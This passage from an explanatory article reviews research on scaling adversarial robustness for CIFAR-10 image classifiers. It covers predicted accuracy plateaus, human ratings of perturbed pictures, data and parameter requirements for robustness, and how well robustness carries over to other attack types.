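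Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human accuracy, which they put at about 90%, would take around $10^{30}$ operations even with unlimited perfect training images. They equate this to running 25,000 of the fastest chips then available for 3,000 years. It is also about 700 million times the computation they used for their best network. Their fitted values give an accuracy of about 89% at that scale, so the match with people is approximate.

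These figures assume the same family of convolutional networks, the same ten-step attack and the same loss. A better training method would change the constants. Using the same amount of computation as the previous best method, Bartoldson and colleagues raised robust accuracy from 70.69% to 71.59% by training a smaller network, with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million, on more pictures. Wu and colleagues then passed the 73.71% record with a transformer and only 50 million different synthetic pictures.

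The extrapolation to $10^{30}$ operations also goes four billion times beyond the largest run in the fits, which used about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$. The line that converts loss to accuracy cannot hold everywhere, because it gives an accuracy of 126% at zero loss. A second version of the law fits the data about as well but has a minimum loss of 0.52, which lowers the plateau to 87%. The exact plateau is therefore uncertain, but the slow improvement is better supported because it appears in the range the researchers tested.

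Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (2023), a smaller study that did not account for the quality of synthetic pictures. They found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary training. They also had difficulty reproducing some leading methods exactly, which suggests that part of the published progress depends on small details of the training setup.

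### Pictures that no longer show their class

An attack that stays within the 8/255 limit can sometimes change the correct answer for a 32 by 32 picture, although the limit is meant to prevent this. Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test pictures that their best network misclassified, including those that AutoAttack had altered successfully. Three members of the research team named what each altered picture showed and rated their confidence as low or high, then later did the same for the unaltered versions. GPT-4, a language model that accepts pictures, served as a fourth rater.

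The researchers counted an altered picture as valid if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid. About 39% of the invalid pictures were deceptive, meaning that most raters made the same wrong choice as the network. In one, a horse had come to look like a dog. The other invalid pictures were ambiguous and showed no clear object of the original class.

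On average, the three people named about 64% of the altered pictures correctly. The researchers assumed that the three people would also have been right on all 7,371 pictures that the network classified correctly under attack, which gives an estimated human accuracy of 90.46% over the whole test set. On the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

Only three people rated the pictures, and all of them knew the research. They also misclassified more than a tenth of the unaltered versions, so some of the pictures were hard to name even before the attack. A larger group of outsiders might disagree with them about which pictures are valid.

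A more basic limit is that the attacks were designed to fool the network, not people. The network's accuracy of 73.71% was measured on the most harmful pictures AutoAttack could find for it, whereas people's estimated accuracy of 90.46% is for pictures chosen to fool the network. If an attacker could search for the changes that most confuse a person, within the same limit of 8/255, human accuracy would be lower. Nobody knows by how much, so the study does not give a human robust accuracy directly comparable with the network's.

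The result means that a little over a quarter of the best network's apparent 26-point shortfall comes from a fault in the test, and the rest is real errors. Of the 10,000 test pictures, 7.3% became invalid, and 19% were still recognisable but fooled the network.

When the researchers removed the invalid pictures, the network's robust accuracy rose to 79.49% and the human estimate rose to 96.46%. The gap between them stayed at about 17 points.

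Removing these pictures may also overstate the network's robustness. AutoAttack keeps one successful perturbation for each picture. If that perturbation makes a frog unrecognisable, a fainter one might still fool the network while leaving the frog recognisable. The network would then be brittle on a picture that the corrected test leaves out. If only perturbations that preserve the class count, AutoAttack's results put the network's accuracy over all 10,000 pictures between 73.71% and about 81%.

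The share of invalid pictures also depends on the network under attack. Gaziv and colleagues found that perturbations designed for robust networks change what people see far more than those designed for ordinary networks. Invalid pictures should therefore explain little of why an ordinary network has 0% robust accuracy, but they should explain more of the errors as networks become more robust.

Adversarial training can produce invalid pictures too. Bartoldson and colleagues show a horse that looks partly like a dog after the ten-step attack used in training. The picture is still labeled "horse", so the network may sometimes learn the wrong answer. They suggest removing such pictures from the training data as well as from the test.

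Bartoldson and colleagues treat the human estimate and the predicted plateau, both about 90%, as support for each other. Invalid pictures are a plausible reason for a limit below 100%, but the close match may be partly luck. The plateau could be 87% under the other version of the law, and the human figure depends on three raters and one network.

### Why robustness needs more data

A network may need far more examples to become robust than to become accurate. Prach and Lampert (2024) proved this for an artificial problem in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*. The problem can be worked through for a training set the size of CIFAR-10's.

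Suppose each example is a list of 23 numbers. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, and a fixed table gives the correct label for every combination. The last number is tiny, and its sign always matches the label. A classifier that uses only the last number is easy to learn and right every time.

An attacker can set the tiny number to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the table. The table has $2^{22}$ entries, or about 4.2 million, and 50,000 training examples can reveal at most 1.2% of them. If the other entries are random, the classifier can only guess them, so its average robust accuracy cannot exceed about 50.6%. A perfectly robust classifier still exists, because one that had the whole table could look up every answer. Each number added to the list doubles the table, so the data needed grows exponentially with the length of the list.

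The tiny number is an extreme case of the fragile features that Ilyas and colleagues found in photographs. Classifying real pictures is much easier than this problem because similar pictures usually have the same label, so a network can apply what it learns from one to another. The theorem therefore shows that data needs can differ greatly, but not that they differ by that much on CIFAR-10.

Prach and Lampert then looked for a milder version of the effect in real pictures. They used networks whose output can never change by more than the picture does, measured in Euclidean length. This property let them prove a lower bound on robust accuracy for perturbations of length up to 36/255 (about 0.14). More training data reliably raised this bound on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

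The networks could fit their training pictures robustly but failed on new ones, so the problem was too little data, not too little capacity. Some faint patterns that account for a tiny share of the variation between pictures were enough for good accuracy on unperturbed pictures. A small perturbation can erase these patterns, so a robust classifier cannot rely on them and has a harder problem to learn from the same pictures.

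This agrees with the gains from extra photographs and synthetic pictures on RobustBench. It also suggests why those gains slow down, since each new synthetic picture resembles earlier ones.

### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that robustness also places a demand on the size of a network. A network needs only about $n$ parameters to fit the labels of $n$ training examples. To fit them smoothly, so that the output changes little when the input does, it needs about $n \times d$ parameters, where $d$ is the number of dimensions of the input. With $p$ parameters, its steepest slope is at least roughly

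$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

For CIFAR-10's training set, $n \times d$ is $50{,}000 \times 3{,}072$, or about 150 million. A network with 1.5 million parameters that fits all the labels would have a minimum slope about ten times that of one with 150 million.

The condition is necessary for a smooth fit but not sufficient. A smooth network of that size can exist, but training still has to find it, and ordinary training does not reward smoothness between the training pictures. A function can also be smooth around the 50,000 training pictures but wrong on new ones, as Prach and Lampert observed.

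A network can have high robust accuracy with fewer than 150 million parameters. The network with 79 million reached 71.59%. The law applies to networks that fit their training labels almost exactly, including any noise in them, and adversarially trained networks often do not. Photographs also vary in far fewer directions than their 3,072 values allow. If $d$ counts only those directions, the required size is much smaller.

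For a network that trains on 300 million different synthetic pictures, however, $n \times d$ is about $9 \times 10^{11}$, roughly 2,500 times the number of parameters in the 73.71% network. That network is far too small to fit all of its training examples both smoothly and exactly. The law is a reason to expect larger networks to help, but it does not give the size a network would need to become robust.

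### How much further scale could go

The main reason for optimism is that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen steadily, by about 31 points since 2018, while clean accuracy has risen from 87% to 96%. Better generators would raise the predicted limit, and new designs such as transformers have already improved on the networks in the scaling study. The benchmark also makes the remaining problem look somewhat larger than it is. The ImageNet results suggest that methods developed on tiny images still work with very large networks and datasets.

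But recent gains have been small for the amount of data they required. RobustBench's best result on CIFAR-10 rose by about three points between 2023 and 2024, and that took six times as many synthetic images. Larger models have the same problem, at least for text, where Howe and colleagues found that they learn more from each attacked example but gain less from each unit of computation. Further scaling will probably add several points on CIFAR-10, but it is unlikely to remove most of the remaining errors unless the training method also improves.

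Nearly all of these results also concern a single threat model. Wang and colleagues trained their billion-parameter network only against L-infinity attacks, then tested it against other kinds. Its robust accuracy was 70.4% against perturbations of Euclidean length 2, almost the same as its 71.0% against L-infinity attacks of size 4/255. Against L1 attacks that could change the values by a total of 75, enough to turn 25 pixels from black to white, its robust accuracy was 46.7%. Both figures were at least 12 points higher than those of earlier networks trained in the same way, so scale can improve a network's resistance to attacks not used in its training.

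After that improvement, more than half of the pictures were still vulnerable to the L1 attacks. On CIFAR-10, training against L-infinity attacks gives little protection from an attacker who can change 20 pixels. The 74% and the predicted 90% therefore apply only to faint changes of up to 8/255, and a network could reach either figure and still fail when a few pixels change completely.
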